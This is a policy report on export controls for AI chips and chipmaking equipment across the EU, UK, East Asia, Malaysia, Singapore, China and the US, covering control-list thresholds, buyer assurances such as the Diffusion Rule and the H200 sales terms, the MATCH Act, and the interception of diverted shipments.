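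The EU copies Wassenaar's entries into its own list under the same numbers, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) shows how they work. Entry 4A003 covers computers whose "adjusted peak performance" (APP) exceeds 70. This measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the long format that physicists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions:

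APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, a type found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The sum includes processors that share memory directly, but not separate machines on an ordinary network.

An H100 does up to 67 trillion such operations per second and does not seem to meet the definition of a vector processor, so its APP is about 20. A standard server holds eight H100s, linked so that each chip can read the others' memory. If that counts as sharing memory, which seems the natural reading, the server's APP is about 161 and the entry covers it.

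Entry 4A003 covers the older H100 server but not a server with eight B300s, although each B300 has more than three times the H100's total processing performance (TPP), the American measure. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuitry from the B300 because AI work hardly uses it. Eight B300s together therefore do only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, for an APP of 3.

A neighboring entry covers "neural computers", defined as hardware that can itself change the weights and number of its connections in response to earlier data. This describes experimental chips modeled on the brain, but not Nvidia chips, which keep a network's weights in ordinary memory like any other data.

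Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have long known that performance thresholds for computers go out of date. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) describes a plenary that relaxed them partly for that reason. Raising a threshold fixes the problem only if it still measures the capability that the control is meant to restrict.

No Wassenaar computer entry covers model weights as such. The entries for software and technology mostly concern what is needed to develop, produce or use listed equipment, and building a server does not require a chatbot's weights. The closest match is entry 4D004, which covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for that, but a developer who fine-tuned one solely to write exploits would find it harder to argue that the entry does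 not apply. Publishing the weights would probably end the control, because the list exempts software in the public domain.

### Agreements without Russia

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that Russia's veto of several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists had led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt controls that its members had already discussed. The United States encouraged this in September 2024, when BIS listed quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment but let exporters send them without a license to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

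Finland's control list covering AI chips took effect in September 2024, more than a year before the EU had a similar entry. The *National Control List* (2024), in a translation from Aalto University, includes processors with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more and mentions graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units by type.

Article 10 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets one member state require a license for an item on another's national control list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition of the compilation, which contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. But each of the other governments must choose to use this power, and an exporter refused a license in Finland could look for a supplier in a member state that has not used it.

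A common European list avoids that problem, but the Commission can add an item only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the international regimes or treaties. A Russian veto at Wassenaar therefore seemed to block additions to the EU list as well. The member states got around this on May 23, 2025, by telling the Commission that they had all accepted, as members of Wassenaar, commitments to control additional items. The legal reasoning is a little strained, since Wassenaar itself had not agreed to those controls, but the regulation refers to commitments that states accept as members, not to decisions of the whole body. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites the Financial Times as saying that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

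### The EU's chip entries

The resulting "500 series" entries took effect on November 15, 2025. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and 4A507 covers computers and components that contain one. The EU adopted the American formula for TPP almost word for word but set a higher threshold than the American 4,800. The H100 was well above the EU threshold, but the A100, which the United States had controlled for three years, fell below it with a TPP of 4,992.

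A second round closed most of that gap. Since November 20, 2026, the list has also covered chips designed for data centers that have a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The A100 now needs a license because its density is 6.0, but the H20, at 2.9, still doesn't.

American and European controls treat gaming cards differently. The RTX 4090's TPP is above the American threshold but below 6,000, and the new European band does not cover it because Nvidia did not design it for data centers. The European entry does cover its successor, the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of about 6,700, however Nvidia markets it, because the data center condition applies only to the lower band.

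A chip on the EU's control list needs authorization for export outside the EU. A standing authorization called EU001 covers eligible shipments to nine partners, including Japan, the UK and the United States, but not to Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. National authorities decide on the other licenses. EU sanctions ban the sale of anything on the list to Russia. China faces no comparable ban, so the Dutch and German authorities could in principle decide differently about the same Chinese buyer.

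The 500 series also corrected an old formula for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The list estimates the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and K is a constant that reflects how advanced the manufacturing process is. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, which gives a smallest feature size of 50 nanometers, just outside its limit of 45. The EU's new entry sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometers for the same machines, and it covers them if they can also align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometers. Chinese factories had been using such machines to make advanced chips for years while the Wassenaar formula left the machines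 off the control list.

The parts of the EU list on computers, software and related technology have no entry for model weights, and the 2026 additions did not create one.

### Britain, the Netherlands and East Asia

**United Kingdom.** Britain followed the EU closely. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes regulations that would introduce "similar" 500-series entries. The EU's 2026 additions carry over automatically only in Northern Ireland, where the EU regulation applies as amended, according to a note in the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025). A Belfast dealer selling an A100 to a buyer in Dubai therefore has to check the EU's new band, while a London dealer checks the British list. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that Norway, which is also outside the EU, will copy the 2026 changes.

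**The Netherlands.** The Dutch government applies the EU's chip controls, as every member state does. Its additional national controls cover chipmaking equipment, because the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, ASML, is Dutch. The government began requiring export licenses for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners in September 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models a year later.

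Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, including tools from Tokyo Electron and Nikon. It avoided naming China, but it gives exporters easier terms for about forty friendly countries and regions, and China is not one of them.

**South Korea.** Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. South Korea applies the Wassenaar list and protects certain chipmaking know-how as national core technology. But a US export control from December 2024 is what stops Korean companies from selling this memory to China.

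**Taiwan.** Taiwan cannot join Wassenaar because most members do not recognize it as a state, but its list of strategic high-tech goods largely follows the EU's. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need permission to send either of them strategic goods. The move was notable because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had made the die in a Huawei processor.

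| Jurisdiction | Are AI chips listed? | Measure | Are model weights listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, including the Netherlands | Yes | TPP of 6,000, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 for data center chips | No |
| United Kingdom | Probably, under entries similar to the EU's of 2025 | Probably TPP of 6,000 | No known entry |
| Japan | Powerful computers are; a separate AI chip entry is unconfirmed | APP above 70 | No known entry |
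| South Korea | Powerful computers are; a separate AI chip entry is unconfirmed | APP above 70 | No known entry |
| Taiwan | Powerful computers are; adoption of the EU's chip entries is unconfirmed | APP above 70 | No known entry |

The gaps in East Asian controls matter less than they would for most goods because the foreign direct product rule already covers sales of nearly all the leading AI chips from Taiwan or South Korea. Listing the chips locally would mainly add enforcement by local customs officers and prosecutors.

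### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia issued a directive on July 14, 2025, requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or ship them through Malaysia to another country. Anyone doing so must also notify the trade ministry at least 30 days in advance. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) lists the directive under the country's Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry used a general power over unlisted goods while it considered whether to add the chips to its strategic list.

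The phrase "US origin" in Malaysia's directive is ambiguous. Customs services often assign a chip to the country where its silicon was made, which for an H100 is Taiwan. Under that reading, the directive would miss nearly all the chips it was meant to cover. Malaysian officials clearly had Nvidia's chips in mind, but a defendant could argue that those chips are not of US origin.

The directive also does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia, including those that Chinese companies rent, but the government is now asking for more information about them. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. Regulators could partly check one figure against the other. Ten thousand H100s in regular use draw more than 10 megawatts, so an operator that reported importing that many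 but used only 2 megawatts would need to explain the difference, though the chips might simply be idle. Washington's November rule gives Malaysia a reason to be diligent, because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, and its control list follows the international regimes. In February 2025 the minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore enforces controls agreed multilaterally but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. Tan added that chips physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, although sales billed there were a far larger share.

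Nine days after that statement, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. Fraud law let prosecutors act without first deciding whether Singapore's strategic goods list covered the chips, and a conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. But the charge depends on the supplier having been deceived. If a supplier knows where the servers are going and sells them anyway, Singapore has to rely on that list.

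### China's own controls

China has built an export control system that resembles the American one. Its Export Control Law dates from 2020, and detailed regulations on dual-use items, with a single national list, took effect in December 2024. *China amplia restrições a entidades da UE e expande controle de exportação* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the commerce ministry used both to ban dual-use exports to 14 organizations in the EU, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall and a Polish university, and ordered companies to stop shipments already under way. The ministry also forbade people outside China to pass these organizations dual-use items of Chinese origin, a kind of reexport control that China has long criticized the United States for using.

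China's strongest leverage comes from raw materials, because it dominates the refining of gallium and germanium, which are used in some semiconductors and optical equipment. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of export controls on these materials for the United States, but only for two months, from November 28, 2026 to January 27, 2027, whereas the previous suspension lasted a year.

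China controls exports of algorithms through a separate catalog of banned and restricted technologies. In August 2020, while the U.S. government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Chinese officials added technology for recommending content to individuals based on their data. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, then needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer its recommendation algorithm to an American buyer. The entry depends on what an algorithm does, so a company can tell whether it applies without counting operations. It is not a general control on model weights, and Chinese developers have continued to publish theirs.

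China also restricts imports, mostly without publishing rules. In the autumn of 2025, the Financial Times reported that customs officers were searching for Nvidia chips at major ports, and Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers not to use foreign AI chips. Private companies may still be eager to buy these chips. Chinese officials are now helping to keep out some of the same hardware that American officials are trying to stop from reaching China.

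### One server from Taiwan to Shenzhen

Suppose a Singaporean trading company orders a server with eight H100s from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The company says the server is for a data center in Johor but has already promised it to a buyer in Shenzhen.

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit for strategic goods, and the server probably counts as one because its adjusted peak performance (APP) is about 161. US law also applies through the foreign direct product rule. Since November 2026, the shipment to Singapore has needed a US license unless the buyer is headquartered in the US or has a US parent.

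Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires a permit to send a listed computer on to Malaysia, and customs has little reason to refuse one if the papers are in order. US law treats the same shipment as a reexport, which needs a separate US license. A trading company that lied to the manufacturer may also have committed fraud under Singapore's criminal law.

Malaysia requires no strategic permit when the server arrives. Sending it on to China requires a permit and 30 days' notice under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, and a license under US law. The US might grant the license, since an H100 is weaker than the H200 and could qualify for case-by-case review. But the applicant would have to name the buyer and meet the conditions on volume and remote users that apply to such sales.

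An importer in Shenzhen must declare a server and pay tax on it, and officials may disapprove of the purchase, but Chinese law does not punish the buyer for breaking the American export rule. Under regulations from 2021, Beijing can order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified.

Until the server reaches the Malaysian border, every government relies on the same false statement about the data center in Johor. Three sets of officials clear the server, but two more permits add little if nobody checks whether the data center ordered anything. If the server held B300s instead of H100s, its APP would fall to about 3, and Taiwan and Singapore would no longer control it under the Wassenaar entry. Unless they have adopted a TPP entry, only US law and the Malaysian directive would apply.

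### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers worry more about allies' chipmaking equipment than about their lists of controlled chips, because a factory can produce processors for years. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies servicing as a major gap. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, even where their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machines. A scanner needs spare parts, software and regular adjustment by specialists, so a ban on servicing would reduce the capacity China already has, while a ban on sales only limits its growth.

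The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would press allies to close the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main controls. One would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to any customer in China. The other would set a presumption of denial for equipment, parts and support going to any factory of five named companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying tools for older plants and later moving them to advanced ones.

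Officials would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories. Allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. Washington has leverage over ASML because the company's scanners use light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego.

Congress has softened the bill since April. It dropped a ban on cryogenic etching tools, and Eastland reports that companies will need American permission to service restricted machines but will not be banned from doing so. That change gives the executive branch back some of the discretion the bill was meant to remove. Negotiators agreed in early December to attach the bill to the defense bill. According to The Korea Times, the White House had offered technical comments on it in November but had not endorsed it.

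The threat may work, because the Dutch and Japanese governments have yielded to American pressure before and ASML could not easily replace its American parts. But those governments would bear most of the burden. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, and Beijing can retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in the autumn of 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers soon warned of stoppages. A deadline in American law also makes it hard for a Dutch minister to present a new control as the Netherlands' own decision.

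### Leaks and delays

Sales of chipmaking equipment are the best evidence that buyers can get around unilateral controls by turning to other countries. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, but the main Dutch rules did not take effect until September 2023. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Some of those sales filled a backlog of old orders, and much of the equipment was for ordinary chips, but Chinese factories were clearly buying what they could before the rules tightened. However, if the United States had waited for the Dutch and Japanese, American companies would have kept selling to the same factories in the meantime.

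Chinese buyers cannot replace Nvidia's H100 with a Dutch or Japanese chip, because no company in either country sells a rival. They have to rent chips abroad or get someone to divert them. Allied chip controls do little to prevent this unless they apply in the countries where the chips are rented or diverted. The EU's control list, for example, does not apply in Johor, Malaysia.

Critics are also right that consensus is too slow. The A100 went on sale in 2020, the United States controlled it in 2022, and the EU listed it in November 2026, when it was three generations old. Wassenaar still has no entry based on what makes the chip useful for AI. Even without a Russian veto, 42 governments with different industries would have taken time to agree on a threshold, and Nvidia needed only weeks to design around the American one.

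For AI chips, acting first and recruiting other countries afterwards has been the better course, and the EU's adoption of the American formula suggests that others will follow. This works less well with governments like Singapore's, which distinguishes between controls agreed multilaterally and controls imposed by one country. If Wassenaar replaced its 64-bit measure with total processing performance (TPP), Singapore would have its own commitment to stop a B300 server, but Russia can block that change indefinitely. An agreement among the US, the EU and the UK does not give Singapore such a commitment.

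## Promises required of buyers and their governments

In the Johor example, officials in three places cleared a server because they believed one trading company's statement about its customer. That statement is a simple buyer assurance, which is a promise by a buyer or its government about how it will use and protect an imported item. Since January 2025, American officials have designed much more demanding assurances for AI chips and abandoned most of them.

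### Certificates, conditions and agreements

An end-user certificate is a signed statement that names the goods, their purpose and the people who will use them, and it binds whoever signs it. For many licensed exports to China, BIS also requires a statement from the Chinese commerce ministry. The buyer usually promises, with no end date, not to pass the goods to a forbidden user. Lying on the certificate breaks US law, and a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, but a manager in Shenzhen is unlikely to face trial in the US. BIS is more likely to put the company on the Entity List, which cuts off its future supply.

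A license condition is a term that the exporting government writes into its permission to export. It binds the exporter first, who must pass on any condition that limits what the buyer may do. The buyer must then obey it too. An American license normally allows shipments for four years, though a condition on use can last longer. If someone breaks the condition, BIS can fine the exporter, revoke the license and refuse the next application. These penalties are a serious threat to a company like Nvidia, whose staff and assets are within reach of American courts.

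In a government-to-government agreement, a state might promise to police reexports, admit American inspectors or keep certain companies out of its data centers. Agreements about AI chips have mostly been political commitments, which last only as long as both governments want them to. No court enforces them, so the supplying government's remedy is to stop approving exports. Nuclear supply agreements can also give the supplying government a right to take the goods back.

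### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule used all three kinds of promise, and it remains the most complete scheme of buyer assurances for AI chips. BIS (2025) issued it a week before President Biden left office. The rule limited the computing power that each country and company could buy, and raised the limit for those that promised more. The quantities below are in H100 equivalents, although the rule set them in total processing performance (TPP).

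| Buyer | Limit | Main promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company based and located in the US or one of 18 allies | None | A one-time certificate |
| Buyer in most other countries | About 50,000 per country for 2025–2027, shared among buyers | License conditions |
| The same, if its government gave assurances | Up to about 100,000 per country | A government agreement as well |
| Validated operator from one of these countries | About 320,000 per company in each approved country by 2027 | Security and reporting duties |
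| Buyer in or from a restricted country | Presumption of denial | None that would earn easier treatment |

Orders under the rule's small-order exception needed only a certificate and did not count toward the country's limit. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most chip orders were in this category.

The ordinary country limit was 790,000,000 TPP, enough for 49,900 H100s or about 14,600 of the newer, more powerful B300s. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would review further applications under a policy of denial.

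Validated operators were data center companies that BIS had approved in advance. A company from the United States or an allied country could get a single approval for data centers almost anywhere, but it could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s, for example, could have placed up to 70,000 in Brazil. Other companies needed a separate approval for each country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sold to validated operators did not count against the host country's allowance, which gave local companies a strong reason to seek approval.

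In return, the operator accepted duties that applied for as long as its approval lasted. It had to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and pay an outside assessor to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and report nearly all ownership stakes held by investors from restricted countries, down to 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower.

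An approved operator would send BIS an inventory of its chips twice a year. Operators with single-country approvals would also have to list their customers. BIS could inspect records on site and revoke the approval of any operator that failed to comply.

The rule was less clear about what governments had to promise. One paragraph required an agreement with the host government for single-country approval, while another said only that officials might seek assurances. If either government later ended the agreement, BIS could revoke the operator's approval. BIS also created a list of countries whose assurances qualified them for the doubled limit, but published the list empty.

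According to *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), the concern behind the rule was that AI companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that some of those governments may not share American priorities or be able to limit Beijing's influence. Country limits addressed this crudely because they did not account for how careful each buyer was. A Polish research institute with excellent security drew on the same national allowance as a trading company with none.

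Poland's position also angered the European Union. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so Washington had divided the single market. Nvidia and Microsoft argued that the limits would drive countries toward Chinese suppliers. The objection was weak in the short run because Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, but a government planning ten years of data centers might well have wanted a second supplier.

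When Commerce abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. A later update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS promised a replacement. The November 2026 repeal also ended the approval program for data centers, though The National Law Review notes that an older program for other validated buyers survives. Nobody knows how well the promises required of buyers and their governments would have worked.

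### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. This approach had a precedent in Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. The US and UAE governments supported an assurance agreement for that deal, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to protect the chips against diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

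Saudi Arabia had already given similar government assurances in order to buy advanced chips, according to a draft American rule that Alper and Nellis saw for Reuters in March 2026.

In November 2025, Commerce approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. If each GB300 is counted as one B300, the limit for each company is 1.89 billion TPP, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a validated operator almost exactly the same amount in one country by early 2026. Commerce said both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them.

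Agreements tailored to one country can reflect its risks. The leading role of American companies in Abu Dhabi also gives Washington more influence over the site than it would have over a purely local operator. But outsiders cannot tell whether the terms G42 accepted are stricter or looser than the Diffusion Rule's, and a company in Kenya that wants the same treatment has no published standard to meet. The November 2026 rule's presumption of approval for the UAE suggests that American officials are satisfied so far.

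### The H200 sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received a 25 percent share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the other terms in January 2026, when it moved these sales to case-by-case review. Its limits on performance and memory bandwidth allow the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Blackwell chips. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit the limits.

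Under the volume limit, a company may send China and Macau at most half the computing power that it has shipped to American customers in the same chip model since that model's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, even if American customers had since moved on to better chips. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.

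An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment in the United States. The easier review standard covers only exports from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route also lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control act forbids charging for license applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tariff applies only within narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth that include the H200 and the MI325X.

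Nvidia has to certify to BIS that no military or military-intelligence user will receive the chips or use them remotely. To do so, it obtains a description of the Chinese buyer's customer checks and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. It also has to describe the buyer's physical security. BIS can penalize Nvidia for a false certification, but if a Chinese customer deceives Nvidia, BIS can do little beyond stopping further sales.

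One condition could affect open-weight models. If a buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its renters may transfer model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would bar Alibaba, which runs a cloud business, from training its next open-weight model on licensed H200s and publishing it, because the application could not list everyone who might download the weights. BIS may not have intended this result, but it would be prudent for Alibaba to ask.

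The US government approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips reached them. Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in July in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August. Each company was understood to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

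That restriction is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in third countries. Hong Kong was one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China in American export law. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were there pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

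Nvidia confirmed in November that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the previous quarter came from licensed Hopper-generation products, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That generation includes the H200, but Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from that chip.

The sales are therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese buyers would have kept their promises, but they do show that American terms, however carefully written, depend on the importing government's cooperation.

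### The March 2026 draft

In early March 2026, American officials were discussing a global system that would have required promises even from close allies. The draft that Alper and Nellis describe set its requirements by the number of chips:

- **Below 1,000:** A buyer could still need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented them from joining a larger cluster.
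- **Up to 100,000:** The buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- **Up to 200,000:** American export control officers might also visit the site.
- **200,000 or more:** The foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centers or provide security guarantees.

Press accounts differ on these tiers. Bloomberg reported that the buyer's government would become involved only when one company had more than 200,000 chips in one country, and that such buyers would have to offer both security promises and investment. Reuters described the two as alternatives. Bloomberg also counted in Nvidia's GB300s, while Reuters did not name a chip. The type of chip matters because 1,000 B300s have the computing power of about 3,400 H100s, so a rule that counted all chips equally would favor buyers of the newest ones.

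Commerce confirmed it was discussing new rules, but said they would follow its Gulf agreements and would not revive Biden's framework. Like that framework, the draft required stronger promises for larger purchases. But Biden's rule let companies in Germany and 17 other allied countries buy without limit, while the draft would have required the German government to vouch for a large German data center.

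Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. The government website gave no reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). An official told Bloomberg that the discussions had been preliminary.

### How the United States monitors exported weapons

American arms sales have carried similar promises for longer. A government that buys American weapons agrees to use them only for approved purposes, keep them secure, and ask before passing them on. The Defense Department checks government-to-government sales through its Golden Sentry program, and the State Department checks commercial sales through its Blue Lantern program. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles, officials count the weapons by serial number, normally once a year.

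Inventories fall behind even under this system. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that they were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. The checks were least complete where the risk of losing weapons was high, though counting missiles near a front line is dangerous and a late inventory is not evidence of theft.

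A government that enforces these promises can also lose the buyer's cooperation. Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Congress imposed an arms embargo the following February. Turkey responded by suspending American operations at military bases and listening posts on its territory. Congress began to relax the embargo within a year and ended it in 1978.

Chips are harder to monitor than Stinger missiles. The buyer of a Stinger is usually an army, so the government that makes the promise also controls the weapon, but most AI chips belong to companies. An inspector can count the servers in a data center but can't tell from the count what they have computed or for whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in China they need the commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer. BIS can restrict exports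 to companies whose governments block the visits, but it then has to decide whether to cut off a major customer over its government's actions.

### Whether a promise survives a change

A buyer that cares only about money will keep its promise if

G < p × L

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise, p is the chance that the supplier finds out and acts, and L is the value of the future supply it would lose. Suppose an operator could earn $100 million by secretly renting chips to a forbidden customer, and would lose $1 billion of future business if BIS cut it off. The promise holds only if the chance of punishment is above 10 percent. Inspections raise p, and annual improvements in Nvidia's chips raise L. But a buyer that already has all the chips it needs, or has found another supplier, has little to lose.

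Suppose a Chinese company buys a Norwegian operator that has 2,000 H100s. The chips stay in the same building, and the company that signed the certificate still exists. If the operator starts using the chips for its new parent, that is a change of use above the November 2026 threshold, so it needs a license. With 700 chips, the operator would be below the threshold, and only the older control on exports "for an entity" from a restricted country might apply. It is doubtful that this control covers a shipment that arrived years before the takeover.

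The Diffusion Rule handled takeovers better, because it required validated operators to report even small Chinese stakes, so BIS could have acted before control changed hands. A bankruptcy would be harder to handle, because lenders often accept chips as security for loans, and a creditor that never signed a certificate could end up owning them. The original contract should therefore require any new owner to accept the same promises before taking possession.

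A cloud operator that rents out chips can keep a promise about remote use only if it knows who its customers are. Under the H200 terms, the exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users when it applies for the license, but the rule does not require regular updates. A busy cloud company gains new customers every day, so the list becomes outdated, though the company's promise to exclude military users still applies to the new customers. The Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly customer lists would have been more useful, but still too slow to stop a six-week training run.

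The buyer may also lack the power to keep the promise. A 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. If an intelligence agency demanded time on a cloud company's H200s, the company would have to break either Chinese law or its promise to Nvidia, and it would probably break the promise.

A new government may not keep its predecessor's promises. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighter jets from the United States under the Shah, but the government that took power after the 1979 revolution had no interest in keeping his promises to Washington. The United States could stop supplying spare parts, but Iran kept the planes and flew them for decades. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS could likewise have revoked an operator's approval after the operator's government ended an agreement, but the chips would have remained. The rule required operators to have procedures to prevent seizure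 of their chips, which might stop thieves but would not let a company hold off its own country's army for long.

Governments change in Washington too, so foreign governments have little reason to pass difficult laws in return for American commitments that may not last a year. A country that had offered assurances in early 2025 to have its limit doubled would have gained nothing, because the limit was gone by May. Ten months later, American officials were considering a different set of promises, but they dropped them within days of the first press reports.

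### Security conditions as trade leverage

Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the March draft could help stop diversion and make large AI data centers more secure. But because the draft applied to the whole world, he also worried that the administration meant to use it to bargain with allies. Commerce did not ease that worry when it cited the Gulf agreements as its model and mentioned that both countries had agreed to invest in the United States. The Diffusion Rule never required such investment, according to *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* in Tom's Hardware.

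Customer checks, inspections and limits on transferring chips clearly serve security, because they make misuse harder to carry out or easier to detect. The 25 percent tariff on the H200 does neither, and a Saudi-financed data center in Texas does not make the chips in Riyadh safer. The promise that Chinese sales will not delay American orders protects American customers, but it also helps preserve the American lead in computing power, which is one purpose of the controls.

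The best argument for investment conditions is that they give the buyer more to lose. If Saudi Arabia owns billions of dollars of data centers in the United States, Washington could freeze them after a serious breach, which raises L in the formula above. But the same investment makes Washington less willing to punish a breach, because American jobs and tax revenue would depend on good relations with the investor. A government that earns a quarter of the price of every H200 also has a reason to keep approving sales. Both incentives weaken the threat of punishment that makes the other promises credible.

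Leverage also affects countries that pose little risk. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes American policy as tightening access to chips while promoting exports of complete American AI systems, including security standards. A government that sees the policy this way may treat a request for inspections as a sales tactic. Washington needs allies to take these requests seriously when it asks for help catching smugglers. The Commerce Department could reduce the suspicion by publishing the security terms it requires, applying them equally to countries with similar risks, and negotiating investment separately. It would lose some bargaining power over rich buyers, but buyers would know that they received the chips because they met the security terms.

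## Intercepting and seizing shipments

When a buyer has lied about where its servers are going, governments can still try to intercept them in transit. American and Malaysian officials have done this several times since 2024, but in the largest prosecution so far, investigators say the servers had already gone to China.

### Four powers over a shipment

Interception means stopping a shipment in transit to inspect or hold it. Officials detain goods when they hold them to check the papers, and they return the goods if nothing is wrong. In a seizure, the state takes the goods because it believes someone has broken the law. The owner keeps legal title until forfeiture, the process that transfers it to the state.

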